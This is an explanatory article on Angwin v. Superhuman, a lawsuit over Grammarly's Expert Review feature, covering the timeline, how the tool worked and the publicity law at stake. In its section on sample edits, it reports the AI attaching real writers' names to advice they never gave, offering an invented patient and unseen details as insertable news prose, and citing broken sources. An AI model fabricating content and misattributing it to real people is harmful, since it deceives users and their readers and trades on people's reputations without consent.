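# Angwin v. Superhuman: the lawsuit over Grammarly's AI "Expert Review" feature

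## The company, the journalist and the events of March 2026

*Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc.* is a lawsuit over the use of real people's names in writing software. The journalist Julia Angwin filed it on March 11, 2026, in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. The defendant, Superhuman, owns Grammarly, a program that corrects and rewrites users' prose. From August 2025, Grammarly offered paying customers a feature called Expert Review, which showed AI-generated editing advice beside the names of novelists, scholars and journalists. Angwin was among them, and she says nobody asked her permission. Superhuman has since withdrawn the feature and apologized for it, but maintains her legal claims have no merit.

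Four terms come up throughout the dispute. A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text of its own; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The right of publicity is a person's legal right to control the commercial use of their name, likeness or other marks of identity. A complaint is the document a plaintiff files to open a civil suit, and its contents remain allegations until the plaintiff proves them. In a class action, one person or a few people sue on behalf of a larger group with the same grievance. Angwin's suit remains a proposed class action until a judge certifies the class. Law360's docket entry, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), lists John G. Koeltl as the judge.

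### Grammarly and its owner

Grammarly dates from 2009. Its free version catches grammatical mistakes and typos. According to *Class Action Complaint* (Angwin, 2026), a $12-a-month version also rewrites sentences, adjusts their tone, checks for plagiarism and AI-generated text, and generates text on request. The company says about 40 million people use Grammarly every day, a figure its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, repeated in *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*, an episode of The Verge's interview podcast *Decoder*. That figure includes free users, so it doesn't show how many people could use Expert Review, which was available only in the paid version.

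According to the complaint, the company claims to earn $700 million a year, and it raised $1 billion in financing in 2025. Casey Newton argued in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, a column for his technology newsletter Platformer, that a standalone writing assistant was a good business in 2009 but had become "a commodity feature" by 2026, because anyone with a chatbot can get better editing from it. He saw the company's recent purchases as a response to that threat. Mehrotra gave a more optimistic account, saying that the scope of the company's work had broadened and that it wanted to bring AI assistance into every program people use.

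The first of those purchases, in December 2024, was Coda, which makes a workspace for shared documents. On July 1, 2025, Reuters, as quoted by the blogger Ben Werdmuller, reported a deal to buy an email program called Superhuman. The whole company renamed itself Superhuman on October 29, 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Grammarly transforms into AI-enabled productivity suite with Superhuman rebrand* (2025) reports that the writing assistant remained Grammarly and the email program became Superhuman Mail. In Grammarly's own announcement, Mehrotra said that AI "should amplify human capability, not replace it." Expert Review had launched a little over two months earlier, under the company's old name, which is why a suit about a Grammarly feature has Superhuman as its defendant.

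Mehrotra had worked at Coda and, before that, had been chief product officer at YouTube, a job he repeatedly mentioned when he had to explain himself in March. He put Superhuman's staff at about 1,500. The company has continued to acquire other businesses since the suit began. *Superhuman buys GPTZero* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that it was acquiring GPTZero, whose software tries to detect AI-written text, for an undisclosed sum. In December it bought the task manager Hoop, according to AlleyWatch's *Superhuman Acquires Hoop, the AI Task Manager Built by Trello’s Early Executives* (2026), which still gave the number of users as 40 million. A round promotional figure like that would not show whether the affair had driven away a modest number of customers.

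### Julia Angwin

Angwin has reported on privacy, technology and business for 25 years, often on how companies collect and use people's information without their consent. At the *Wall Street Journal*, where she worked from 2000 to 2013, she led a privacy investigation team that was a Pulitzer Prize finalist in 2012. Her book *Dragnet Nation* (2014) is about surveillance. She then led investigations at ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, until 2018. That year she co-founded The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology's effects on society, and in 2024 she founded Proof News, a nonprofit journalism studio. When she sued, she was also a contributing Opinion editor at the *New York Times*.

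All of this appears in the complaint, where it supports Angwin's contention that she spent decades building a reputation from which someone else then profited. She also notes that her reporting on Silicon Valley has routinely taken her to California, apparently because two of the bodies of law she relies on are Californian.

In *Why I'm suing Grammarly*, an issue of her newsletter, Angwin (2026) writes that her lawyer, Peter Romer-Friedman, had brought civil rights suits against large technology companies about a decade earlier, based on her reporting at ProPublica. She says she chose him because he understood how to use existing laws to challenge a technology company.

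### From the launch to the lawsuit

On August 18, 2025, Grammarly (2025) announced eight AI "agents," programs that carry out tasks with some independence. One predicted how a reader would react to a draft, another estimated the grade a paper would get, and a third found citations. Grammarly said a fourth, Expert Review, offered "subject-matter expertise and personalized, topic-specific feedback."

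For more than six months, hardly anyone outside the company seems to have noticed Expert Review. Mehrotra later called it "a fairly buried feature" with very little usage and said people took months to find it.

Wired was the first to report on Expert Review, on Wednesday, March 4, 2026. Its reporter wrote that the academics and authors on offer "have nothing to do with this process," in a passage reprinted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*. Two days later, Stevie Bonifield of The Verge tried the feature and found her own colleagues in it. The Verge's *Grammarly is using our identities without permission* lists Nilay Patel, the editor-in-chief, along with David Pierce, Sean Hollister and Tom Warren, none of whom had agreed to appear. Bonifield also found writers from the *New York Times*, *The Atlantic* and other outlets, some with outdated job titles. The A.V.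 Club's *Grammarly's AI is recruiting writers, alive and dead* relays her point that the company could have corrected those titles if it had asked the people concerned.

From this point, many of the people covering the story were also part of it. Newton learned from The Verge's article that he was one of the named experts, the people whose names Expert Review displayed. He signed up for a free trial and ran two drafts through the feature, a colleague's and one of his own. He never got advice under his own name, but he got it under the names of John Carreyrou, who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, the podcaster Kara Swisher, and Angwin. He sent Swisher a screenshot of the advice given under her name. She replied with a message for the company's executives, whom she called "rapacious information and identity thieves."

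Newton's column came out on Monday, March 9, and contained the company's first concession. Superhuman declined to make Mehrotra available for an interview that day, but told Newton that experts could have their names removed by writing to a dedicated email address. In a statement, it said that it wanted people to have "greater control over whether their name is used" and that it aimed to improve the feature, but it did not apologize. The Verge's *Grammarly will keep using authors’ identities without permission unless they opt-out* also complained that Superhuman had neither apologized nor retreated, and that the names would stay in use until their owners objected.

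Angwin read Newton's column that night. She posted about it on Bluesky, a social network, and people began to write to her. One friend told her to look into "name/image/likeness claims," a field of law she had not known existed. Another sent screenshots and videos of the edits that appeared under her name. Some were bland, but one proposed opening a news article about hospital websites with an invented patient called Laura, and offered a button to paste the passage in. Angwin, an investigative reporter, called this deception and wrote that having it attributed to her outraged her. She hired Romer-Friedman, and less than two days after reading the column she was the lead plaintiff in a federal lawsuit.

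On Wednesday, March 11, Mehrotra announced on LinkedIn that Superhuman would disable Expert Review while it rethought the feature. The same day, Angwin filed an 18-page complaint accusing the company of misappropriating the names and identities of "hundreds of journalists, authors, writers, and editors," in breach of New York and California law.

Angwin filed the complaint on Wednesday, March 11, 2026. The court's stamp bears that date, and Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026), published the next day, also gives Wednesday. Angwin gave the day as Thursday in her March 14 newsletter, which must be a slip.

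That Friday, March 13, she made her public case in a *New York Times* essay, calling the product "a deepfake of my mind." She wrote that she would normally end a story about AI exploitation by lamenting the lack of new laws, but that New York's century-old statute could already address the problem. She also argued for a federal right of publicity covering everyone in the country.

Mehrotra gave his fullest answer ten days later, on *Decoder*. Patel, the host, had booked him about a month before to talk in general terms about AI and software, but by the time they recorded, Mehrotra's company had used Patel's name, along with other people's. Patel told Mehrotra that he had not joined the suit. The Verge released the episode on March 23.

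### What Mehrotra apologized for

Mehrotra wrote "I want to apologize" in the LinkedIn post, which The A.V. Club's *Grammarly ditches "Expert Review" after expert rebellion and class action suit* quotes at length. Experts were worried that the agent "misrepresented their voices," he wrote, and the company "fell short on this." In a statement to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026), he said that the feature had "missed the mark." On *Decoder*, he apologized again for having "under-delivered" for experts and said that the feature was bad for both experts and users. He agreed with Patel that software cannot work out how an editor edits from the articles that editor has published.

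Mehrotra regretted the quality of the product and the distress of the people named in it, but he did not concede that Superhuman had needed their permission. When Patel asked whether it had never occurred to anyone that using people's names without asking would make them angry, Mehrotra described what the team had hoped to achieve. He had just said that the team was small, "probably a product manager and a couple engineers." By his own account, he had not spent any time on the feature until the complaints arrived.

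Mehrotra denied the accusations much more firmly than he expressed regret. "We should not be able to impersonate you, period. We did not," he told Patel. He said the names credited the writers whose work had inspired each suggestion, and he called the legal claims "without merit." When Patel objected that the suit is about the commercial use of names, not impersonation, Mehrotra said he would leave the legal arguments to the court.

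A company can be sorry for a bad product and still believe it was lawful. Mehrotra gave an example from his time at YouTube, which was already fighting a large lawsuit from Viacom when he arrived. He said YouTube won and still chose to do more for creators than the law required. But the apology should not be read as an admission of what Angwin alleges. It addresses her complaint that the advice was poor and falsely associated with her, but not her central complaint that the company sold a service using her name without her consent.

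### Whether the withdrawal came before the suit

Mehrotra's LinkedIn post did not mention a lawsuit, an omission Tangermann considered glaring in *Grammarly Forgot to Mention Something in Its Giant Apology*. The sharpest exchange of the *Decoder* interview was about whether a lawsuit existed by then. Patel said that Superhuman had first offered the opt-out and had discontinued the feature "only after the lawsuit." Mehrotra interrupted him, saying, "That's not true, Nilay." He said the company had announced it was withdrawing the feature "well before there was a lawsuit," because the feature did not fit its strategy.

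Reports from the time tend to support Mehrotra on the order of events, though not on the length of the gap. Times Higher Education wrote on March 12 that the announcement had come earlier on the day of the filing. Mehrotra told it that the announcement came "before the claim was filed"; he later told Patel that it came "well" before. The company was one of the publication's sources, so its report is not wholly independent evidence. Engadget's *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers* (2026) is more useful. It covered the withdrawal, and according to a note, its editors added the lawsuit at 5:34 p.m. Eastern time on March 11. Engadget therefore learned of the withdrawal first, although a complaint can sit on a court's docket for some time before a reporter sees it.

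Wired broke the news of the suit, so its account of the timing matters most. According to Tangermann's summary of Wired's report, Ailian Gan, a director of product management at Superhuman, gave Wired a statement "just before the claim was filed", saying "we are sorry" and promising that the company would do things differently. So Superhuman was already backing down when the complaint was filed. Tangermann himself places the filing on Wednesday afternoon, "right around the time" of Mehrotra's apology.

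One account from that day gives the opposite order. On the evening of March 11, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Superhuman had disabled the feature "soon after" Angwin sued. It gave no times, and the phrase may reflect only the order in which the reporter told the story. Platformer attributed the decision to both the chief executive's "overdue reflections" and the class action.

The announcement probably came first, by a few hours at most. If so, Patel was wrong to say that the feature ended only after the suit, and Mehrotra exaggerated when he said "well before." The court's stamp shows the date but not the hour, so the exact gap is unknown. The reports also do not establish when Expert Review actually stopped working, only when Mehrotra announced that it would. The complaint describes the feature in the present tense, which suggests that Angwin's lawyers drafted it while the feature was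 still running.

It is harder to establish whether Superhuman knew a lawsuit was coming. Angwin had been publicly expressing her anger since Monday night, and Wired was in touch with the company shortly before she filed. Executives may have withdrawn the feature because they expected a lawsuit, or they may have been responding to a week of bad press, as Mehrotra maintains. The answer affects how much credit he deserves for the withdrawal, but it matters less to Angwin's claims, which concern the months when the feature was on sale.

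## How Expert Review put names on AI-generated advice

### From a pasted draft to an inserted sentence

On March 9, 2026, Casey Newton pasted into Grammarly a draft by his colleague Ella Markianos about a protest at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He then clicked "expert review," one of about a dozen AI tools in the paid version, and a box opened to explain what was happening.

According to Angwin's complaint, users at this stage saw messages that Grammarly was "reading your text," then "finding experts to review your piece," then "Applying ideas from" various people, each with a short biography. For the protest story, the names included John Carreyrou; Shoshana Zuboff, who popularized the term "surveillance capitalism"; and Claire Wardle, who researches misinformation.

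Comments then appeared beside particular passages, each with an expert's name and a brief instruction. The comments that the complaint lists under Angwin's name include "Simplify technical tracker description" and "Frame legal stakes succinctly." Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion, with a line saying that the expert, or one of the expert's works, had "inspired" it.

The last step was to change the text. Jill Walker Rettberg, a scholar of digital culture, took screenshots of the feature on March 4 and published them in *grammarly generated fake expert reviews by real scholars* (2026). A "Show example" button brought up a rewritten version of the passage, which the user could insert with another click. Rettberg thought it would be hard to use the tool without simply accepting its suggestions.

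Users could influence the topic of the advice, but apparently not choose the expert named on it. Newton could refine his results by clicking automatically generated topic tags, one of which led to experts in "media ethics," but he could not ask for a specific person. Yet in September 2025, Grammarly's product page for the feature, *Expert Review*, described a "Choose Experts" button and said users could type in the names they wanted.

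Others had the same trouble as Newton, though he may have missed the button. Kaitlyn Tiffany of *The Atlantic*, whose account Language Log reprints, pasted in many of her own articles and others that a chatbot had made up for her, but her name never appeared. Rettberg couldn't get her own name to appear either. All three would surely have typed their names into a box if they had found one, so the company had probably removed that option by March.

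Expert Review was at first open to everyone, though the complaint and much of the press coverage describe it as a feature for paying customers. According to Grammarly's launch release, both free and paid users could use the new agents, except for the AI detector and the plagiarism checker, which were only for subscribers. According to the product page, free users could see up to five Expert Review suggestions a day and had to upgrade for unlimited access. Newton and Rettberg both used trials of the paid version, so their accounts do not show whether the free allowance still existed in March. But the names could have reached many people who never paid, and the daily limit gave those people a reason to subscribe.

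### Where the names came from

Newton wrote that Grammarly "curated a list of real people," which suggests that someone at the company picked them. But Mehrotra told The Verge that the names "came right from the popular LLMs" (large language models). He said the feature did what users could do themselves by giving a chatbot a draft, asking who would be most useful to comment on it, and having it base its feedback on those people's most interesting works. His LinkedIn post, quoted by Times Higher Education, also said that the agent drew on other companies' models.

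Most of the evidence supports Mehrotra. The names followed the subject of the text, even in specialized fields. Rettberg tried the tool with Kishonna Gray, who studies Black people's experience of video games. They had Grammarly generate a 1,000-word essay on Black game studies and then asked for an expert review, and the tool named Gray herself. For a text about electronic literature, it named scholars of that subject. Someone compiling a list by hand to attract subscribers might well begin with Stephen King, but would probably not include specialists in electronic literature.

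The mistakes also look like a language model's. Stevie Bonifield, the Verge reporter who had noticed the outdated job titles, later wrote in *Grammarly’s sloppelganger saga* (2026) that the feature's source links were often broken or led to unrelated articles. Language models are prone to inventing plausible references, and their information about a person can be years out of date. Angwin's biography called her "former editor-in-chief at the Markup" and left out Proof News, her newer venture, and her role at the *New York Times*.

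A neglected list could also contain stale biographies, so they are weaker evidence than the range of names. The complaint quotes Angwin's biography as calling her a "Pulitizer Prize finalist," which might even suggest a human author, since language models seldom misspell such common words. However, the complaint has typing errors of its own, and this may be another.

The Verge found Tiffany among the experts, but Tiffany could not get the feature to show her own name. Failed attempts like hers could happen whether a model chose new names for each draft or a program matched drafts to a fixed list. The old "Choose Experts" button suggests more strongly that there was no fixed list, because a company using one would have had little reason to let users type in any name they liked.

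Newton described Expert Review as a ChatGPT prompt turned into a button, which is close to Mehrotra's description, and rightly objected that Grammarly had made a product of something chatbots could already do. The company decided to prompt the models for real people and to display their names. It also used some of the names to explain the feature. According to Bonifield, screenshots on a help page, since removed, showed Stephen King, Neil deGrasse Tyson and Carl Sagan. Somebody at Grammarly must have chosen or at least approved those images.

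Alex Gay, a marketing executive at Superhuman, told The Verge that the experts appeared because their published works were "publicly available and widely cited." That may explain why a model could produce their names, but not why the company needed to show them.

### What the company recorded

Mehrotra said that Superhuman had "logged all the different interactions" with the feature. When Patel asked whether the company knew how often each name had appeared, Mehrotra answered that the data was "not tagged that way." He expected to have to produce the data for the lawsuit, where it could help establish who belongs to the proposed class.

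Even without tags, engineers can extract the names if the logs contain the text of the suggestions, although without a master list they would need software that recognizes names in general. If the logs record only that a user opened the tool or clicked on a comment, recovering the names may be impossible. Running the same drafts through the models again would not reliably reproduce the original names, because a language model can give different answers to the same request.

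The product page said that Grammarly stored data from a user's "working environment" only temporarily while an agent was at work. The phrase probably refers to the user's document and may not cover the suggestions, but the statement is still a reason not to assume that complete records exist.

Mehrotra also told Patel that the number of appearances was "very small" for "basically everybody." If nobody had tagged the data by name, he presumably inferred this from the feature's low overall use. That inference is reasonable for an obscure game scholar but weaker for someone like Angwin, whose name might have come up whenever a user wrote about technology and privacy.

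### The sample edits

The published examples come from a few journalists and scholars who tried the feature briefly, most after the controversy had begun. They had reason to print the worst results, and none ran a systematic test. Grammarly's testimonials have the opposite bias. On the product page, Ruth Oudit, a legal assistant, compared the suggestions for a research proposal to "advice I'd gotten from a mentor."

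Barker (2025) tried Expert Review in October, months before the controversy, for *Grammarly Revisited*, a review for Carleton College. When Barker submitted an old philosophy paper about one of Plato's dialogues, the tool recommended illustrating Socrates's argument with a modern example and credited the philosopher John Dewey as the inspiration. Barker called this "not bad advice per se" but thought it didn't require an expert.

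Newton had a similar reaction to the comment under Carreyrou's name, which advised opening the protest story with sensory imagery, such as "a chant echoing off glass towers or chalk dust in the air." The explanation cited the vivid detail in *Bad Blood*, Carreyrou's book about Theranos. Newton thought the general advice was fine but saw no reason to put a famous reporter's name on it. The specific advice is riskier, because a reporter can use a detail like an echoing chant only if someone at the protest heard it, and the program had no way to check.

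Kara Swisher often gives Newton suggestions, so he could judge the comment under her name better than most people could. He described her actual suggestions as blunt and funny. The comment, which Grammarly said was inspired by her podcast, proposed a narrative digression that he thought would add little.

During his interview with Mehrotra, Patel read out the edit he had received under his own name. The edit, for a headline about a smartwatch, read, "What emotional or stakes-based words could underscore why this launch matters right now?" Grammarly named *The Vergecast*, a podcast Patel co-hosts, as the inspiration. Patel said he had never said anything like it in more than 15 years as an editor, and that *The Vergecast* isn't about editing headlines.

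The worst published example is the opening about Laura, the invented patient, which appeared under Angwin's name. The draft was about hospital websites that sent private health information to Facebook, and Grammarly proposed replacing its first sentence with an anecdote about "a patient searching for relief from a chronic condition." In Angwin's newsletter, the passage continues with Laura booking an appointment online while the site sends Facebook her doctor's name and the treatment she wants.

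Journalists often open an investigation with one person's experience, and an editor might ask for such an opening, but the reporter would then have to find a real patient. Grammarly instead supplied finished prose, including a name and a medical complaint. A user who clicked the button would have added a fabricated person to a news story, on what looked like the advice of an investigative journalist.

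Expert Review also offered a sentence under Angwin's name about whether Meta, Facebook's owner, might be "quietly leveraging this intimate information" to target advertisements or serve its business in "unseen ways." Angwin called it clunky and "weirdly unspecific" in her *New York Times* essay. The sentence also hints at wrongdoing without evidence, a serious fault in an investigative article.

The comments carried different names, but all of them suggested a more dramatic beginning. Angwin's suggestion was to sharpen the opening and lead with a personal stake, Carreyrou's was to start with a vivid scene, and Patel's was to raise the stakes of a headline. A reader who saw these suggestions without the names would have trouble matching them to the right people. Asking readers to try would be a good test of the feature, as would comparing its suggestions with edits the experts had made to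 the same draft.

### Why published work says little about editing

The program had no access to the kind of editing Newton did on Markianos's draft. He looked for ways to tighten the opening and trim the exposition, and he wondered whether the story of one protest could lead into the wider backlash against AI. He and Markianos passed the draft back and forth several times until both were happy with it. Readers of the published column cannot tell which sentences Newton cut, which he questioned and then left alone, or which ideas were his.

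An editor's influence is therefore largely hidden in articles that carry other people's names, and an editor's own articles may have been edited by someone else. Even when a writer works alone, many different sequences of changes could lead to the same finished page. A language model trained on finished pages can learn that Carreyrou uses vivid detail in his own prose, but that does not mean he would ask another reporter for more of it in a story about a protest.

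Mehrotra conceded this point to Patel. He added that a good version of the feature would need editors to show how they would edit particular texts.

The problem is more serious for some of the people named than for others. Stephen King and Helen Sword, two of the experts Rettberg saw, have each written a book about writing, so a program could draw on advice they really gave. Published work also shows what subjects a person cares about. *A lot of journalism folks are offering editing advice as Grammarly's AI "experts"* describes how a reporter for Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, ran a draft about the Grammarly affair through the feature. It produced a comment in the style of Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar, saying that the people named had not given permission. The legal point was relevant and suited to her expertise, which shows that a model can predict which issue a scholar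 might raise, but that is much easier than reproducing how an editor would rework a paragraph.

Rettberg's example falls somewhere in between. The comment under Gray's name recommended being more precise about dates, and the sample text added "In the early 2000s." The explanation said that Gray's scholarship is situated, meaning it ties players' experiences to the events of their time, such as the Black Lives Matter movement. Rettberg found the description of Gray's work recognizable and the advice reasonable, but saw little connection between them. Adding a rough date does not make an essay situated in Gray's sense, so at least here, the explanation looks like a justification attached to a routine edit.

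### Labels, check marks and disclaimers

Mehrotra told Patel that every link in the panel had a disclosure beside it, at both the top and bottom. He said the disclosure made clear that the experts had only inspired the suggestions and had no relationship with the company. Newton saw Swisher's name in blue beside the text, with nothing to indicate that a program had written the comment. Both accounts can be accurate because they describe different parts of the screen.

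| Where the user looked | What appeared there | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress messages | "Applying ideas from" a named person, with a short biography | Angwin |
| Comment beside a passage | The expert's name and a brief instruction | Angwin, Newton |
| Opened comment | A longer suggestion "inspired by" a person or work | Angwin, Newton |
| Side panel | A disclaimer of affiliation and endorsement | Bonifield |
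| Support page | A promise of "insights from" experts, with a disclaimer much further down | Newton |

The disclaimer said references to experts were "for informational purposes only" and did not indicate any affiliation with Grammarly or endorsement by the people named. Newton found it a few hundred words down the support page. Wired quoted a version that said "in this product" instead of the support page's "in Expert Review," so the company evidently put the notice in more than one place. Bonifield confirms that it appeared in the side panel, so Mehrotra was right that the product itself contained a disclosure. Mehrotra said that notice was very clear, but Bonifield, who had used the feature, called it "subtle."

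The short comments shaped users' impression of the feature most, because users saw them first and beside their own words. Angwin compared them to the comment bubbles in Microsoft Word and Google Docs, where a name on a comment normally means that the person wrote it. Grammarly displayed names the same way on comments that the named people had never seen, and users saw the qualification only when they opened the comment or read the panel.

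The meaning of "inspired by" is also open to dispute. In a comment on Language Log's post, J.W. Brewer argued that the words conventionally signal a lack of authorization, much as "inspired by a true story" implies a looser link to the facts than "based on a true story," but acknowledged that the public might not always understand this. Another commenter replied that Grammarly had gone beyond general inspiration by attaching specific advice to specific authors. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, called the company's reliance on the phrase "garbage" in an interview with Times Higher Education. He said the names were there to make the feedback seem more credible.

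Each name also had a check mark next to it. Patel took this to mean that the name was "somehow official," and Bonifield could not establish what it meant. On social networks, a similar mark often indicates that an account belongs to the person named. Superhuman's agent store also labeled the feature "Verified," but that label applied to the software. According to the store listing, *Expert Review*, humans had reviewed verified agents for quality and support. Users had no obvious way to know whether the check marks beside the names had a similar meaning.

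The company's marketing also tended to suggest that human experts reviewed the drafts. Both the store listing and the product page said that Expert Review "feels like having trusted expert reviewers by your side." Further down, the product page said plainly that AI generated the suggestions, so an attentive customer could have worked out that Stephen King was not reading the draft. It would have been harder to work out that King had never agreed to the use of his name, since a statement that he does not endorse a product does not rule out that he licensed his name to it.

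The experts themselves had even less information. The launch release did not mention that real people's names would appear. The copy of the release now on Grammarly's website omits Expert Review and lists only seven agents, though it still announces eight. It also promises students "high-quality feedback" instead of the original "expert-level feedback."

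## What New York and California law forbid

Two of Angwin's four claims against Superhuman rest on California law, and one rests on a New York statute. The fourth, a fallback, rests on the general rule that nobody may keep a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else. All four rules predate Grammarly, and none mentions artificial intelligence. Angwin brings each claim on behalf of experts across the country whom the feature named, although she may not be able to use all four even for herself.

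### California's two rights of publicity

The first claim comes from California's common law, which judges have made through their decisions. Angwin's complaint lists four elements: the defendant used the plaintiff's identity, it took her name or likeness to its own advantage, she did not consent, and she suffered an injury.

Her list follows *Eastwood v. Superior Court*, a 1983 California appeals decision about a tabloid's use of Clint Eastwood's name and picture. The court wrote that a defendant might gain its advantage "commercially or otherwise." Angwin omits only those words, probably because she alleges that Superhuman made money. They could still help her if the company argued that the feature earned nothing because so few people used it.

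Angwin says Superhuman met the first three elements by putting the experts' names in a tool it sold, without asking them. She says the company injured them by invading their privacy, taking away their control over the commercial use of their names, associating them with work they had not seen, and paying them nothing.

The second claim is under California Civil Code section 3344, which dates from 1971. The current text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3344*, imposes liability on anyone who "knowingly uses another's name" without prior consent, either "on or in products, merchandise, or goods" or in advertising or selling products, goods or services.

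Angwin alleges that Superhuman used the names to sell access to Expert Review and related products. She does not rely on section 3344's ban on using names in products, although the names appeared inside the program. This may be because the word "services" appears only in the part of the statute about advertising and selling, and Superhuman could argue that a monthly subscription to writing software is a service. Courts applying section 3344 also require a direct connection between the use of the name and the commercial purpose, which Angwin tries to show by alleging that the names were central to the tool.

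The statute's "knowingly" requirement, which the common-law claim lacks, may be harder for Angwin to meet. Mehrotra has said that the names came from other companies' language models. Superhuman knew that Expert Review displayed real people's names, because its help page showed some of them, but it may not have known before the complaints began that Angwin's was among them. If the statute required knowledge of each name, her claim could cover only the feature's last few days. A court would have good reason to reject that reading because it would reward a company for not checking what its product displayed.

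California amended section 3344, effective January 1, 2026. The current text gives a defendant two business days to comply with a court order to remove someone's name. It doesn't mention digital replicas, meaning computer-made copies of a person's voice or likeness, although the lawyer Nicholas Schneider writes in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (2026) that the amendment extended the section to them. Angwin doesn't need a rule about replicas, because Grammarly displayed her actual name.

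### New York's answer to *Roberson*

New York's statute grew out of a dispute over flour advertisements. A milling company had put the portrait of Abigail Roberson, a young woman from Rochester, on thousands of posters without her consent. In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902), the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled against her by four votes to three. The majority held that New York's common law recognized no right of privacy, but said the legislature could forbid this kind of advertising.

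The legislature did so the next year. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, New York was the first state to recognize such a claim.

Angwin's complaint dates the enactment of section 50 to 1909, but New York first enacted the prohibition in 1903, as chapter 132 of that year's laws. In 1909, the legislature reorganized the state's general laws and placed the provisions in a new Civil Rights Law as sections 50 and 51. The error in the date does not affect her claim.

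The 1903 act covered names, portraits and pictures. The legislature added voices in 1995, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York*, and the current text also covers likenesses. Angwin's claim does not depend on these additions. Herrick's *A Historical Retrospective on New York's Right of Privacy Law* traces the first use of the term "right of publicity" in connection with the statute to a 1953 federal appeals decision about chewing gum and baseball cards.

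Section 50 makes it a misdemeanor to use the name of "any living person" for advertising or trade without first getting that person's written consent. The wording in FindLaw's *Civil Rights Law*, current to January 2026, matches Angwin's quotation. Section 51 lets the person sue. Frankfurt Kurnit says that no state has ever enforced a misdemeanor law of this kind, so in practice only the civil action matters.

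In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025), Judge J. Paul Oetken, who sits in the same court as Koeltl, listed four things a plaintiff must prove: that the defendant used the plaintiff's name, portrait, picture or voice, within New York, for advertising or trade, and without written consent.

Angwin should have little difficulty proving the first and last of these. Grammarly displayed her name, and Superhuman has never claimed that it asked her permission. Its later offer to remove experts who wrote in does not help its case, because the statute requires consent beforehand. The experts also don't need to be famous or have commercially valuable identities, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap, which cites the 1984 Court of Appeals decision *Stephano v. News Group Publications*. An obscure game scholar therefore has the same right as Stephen King, at least if the scholar lives in New York.

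To show use within the state, Angwin alleges that Superhuman has an office in New York City and provided Expert Review to thousands of people in the court's district. In a case against Lovo, which sold AI-generated voices, Oetken accepted similar allegations that many of the company's customers were in New York and that it had not excluded the state from its online marketing.

He contrasted these with two cases that failed. In one, the plaintiff alleged use "throughout the world" without mentioning New York. In the other, the defendant prepared promotional materials in New York, but only for an audience elsewhere. If Koeltl follows the same approach, it won't matter that Superhuman built Expert Review in California, as long as New Yorkers used it.

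The remaining element, advertising or trade, is where the two sides disagree most.

Sections 50 and 51 date from 1903. Courts have said they must read the law narrowly, but the Court of Appeals has also held that its general terms can cover new technology. Oetken relied on that holding when he let two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, pursue claims over AI copies of their voices.

Another judge of the same court does not have to follow that ruling, but Angwin asks less of the court than the actors did. Lovo had sold their voices under invented names, "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman," so the actors had to show that people would recognize them. Grammarly displayed Angwin's own name with a short biography.

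The three publicity claims compare as follows.

| | California common law | California section 3344 | New York sections 50 and 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose name** | Any living person's | Any living person's | Any living person's |
| **Kind of use** | To the defendant's advantage, commercial or otherwise | On or in products, or to advertise or sell products or services | For advertising or purposes of trade |
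| **Consent** | In any form | Beforehand, in any form | Beforehand, in writing |
| **State of mind** | No knowledge required | Knowing use | Knowledge needed only for exemplary damages, a punitive award |
| **Where the use occurs** | No express limit | No express limit | Within New York |

### Whether a New Yorker can use California's laws

The two California claims may fail because Angwin lives in New York. A federal court hearing state-law claims decides which state's law applies by following the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits. Koeltl sits in Manhattan, so he must follow New York's rules.

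The leading case is *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court above Koeltl's. Ginger Rogers, the film star who danced with Fred Astaire, sued over Federico Fellini's *Ginger and Fred*, a film about two Italian cabaret performers who imitated Rogers and Astaire. Judge Jon Newman wrote that the law of the plaintiff's domicile, or permanent home, governs a publicity claim.

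Rogers was domiciled in Oregon, whose courts had not yet defined the right. Newman therefore faced "the uncertain task of predicting what the New York courts would predict" about Oregon law. He concluded that Oregon's courts would allow the title, and Rogers lost.

Newman took the domicile rule from the New York Court of Appeals' *Southeast Bank v. Lawrence* (1985). The estate of the playwright Tennessee Williams had tried to stop the owners of a Manhattan theater from naming it after him. The court treated the right of publicity as personal property and applied the law of Florida, where Williams was domiciled when he died. Florida gave the right only to a surviving spouse or children, or to someone the person had licensed while alive. Williams had no surviving spouse or children and had licensed no one, so his estate had no claim.

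Newman wrote that the New York court had "clearly stated" the rule for publicity claims. That was a generous reading, since the short opinion concerned a dead man's property, and the court said only that the right was property "for choice of law purposes, at least." But later judges have followed Newman. In *Choice of Law and the Right of Publicity* (2019), the law professor Mary LaFrance calls the domicile rule "firmly entrenched" in New York. She describes *Cummings v. Soul Train Holdings* (2014), where a judge in Koeltl's court dismissed an Illinois man's New York claims even though the defendants were New Yorkers. His claim under Illinois law then failed because of an exception in that state's statute.

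Under this rule, Angwin can sue only under New York law. Her domicile is hardly open to dispute, because she pleads that she is a citizen of New York to help show that a federal court can hear the case, and citizenship for that purpose depends on domicile. Reporting trips to California do not change her domicile.

Her complaint partly answers this question by alleging that Superhuman committed the wrong primarily at its San Francisco headquarters, where it collected information on the experts, built Expert Review and distributed it to the rest of the country. This makes the case look more like an ordinary tort, or civil wrong, than a property dispute. In a tort case, the place of the conduct may matter more than where the victim lives.

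LaFrance gives some support to that view. She argues that courts using the domicile rule confuse who owns property with whether someone has damaged it. The law of a person's home is a sensible guide to inheritance, but most publicity cases don't involve inheritance. She also finds that federal judges in New York treat a publicity claim as property and a privacy claim as a tort, even when both rest on sections 50 and 51 and the same facts.

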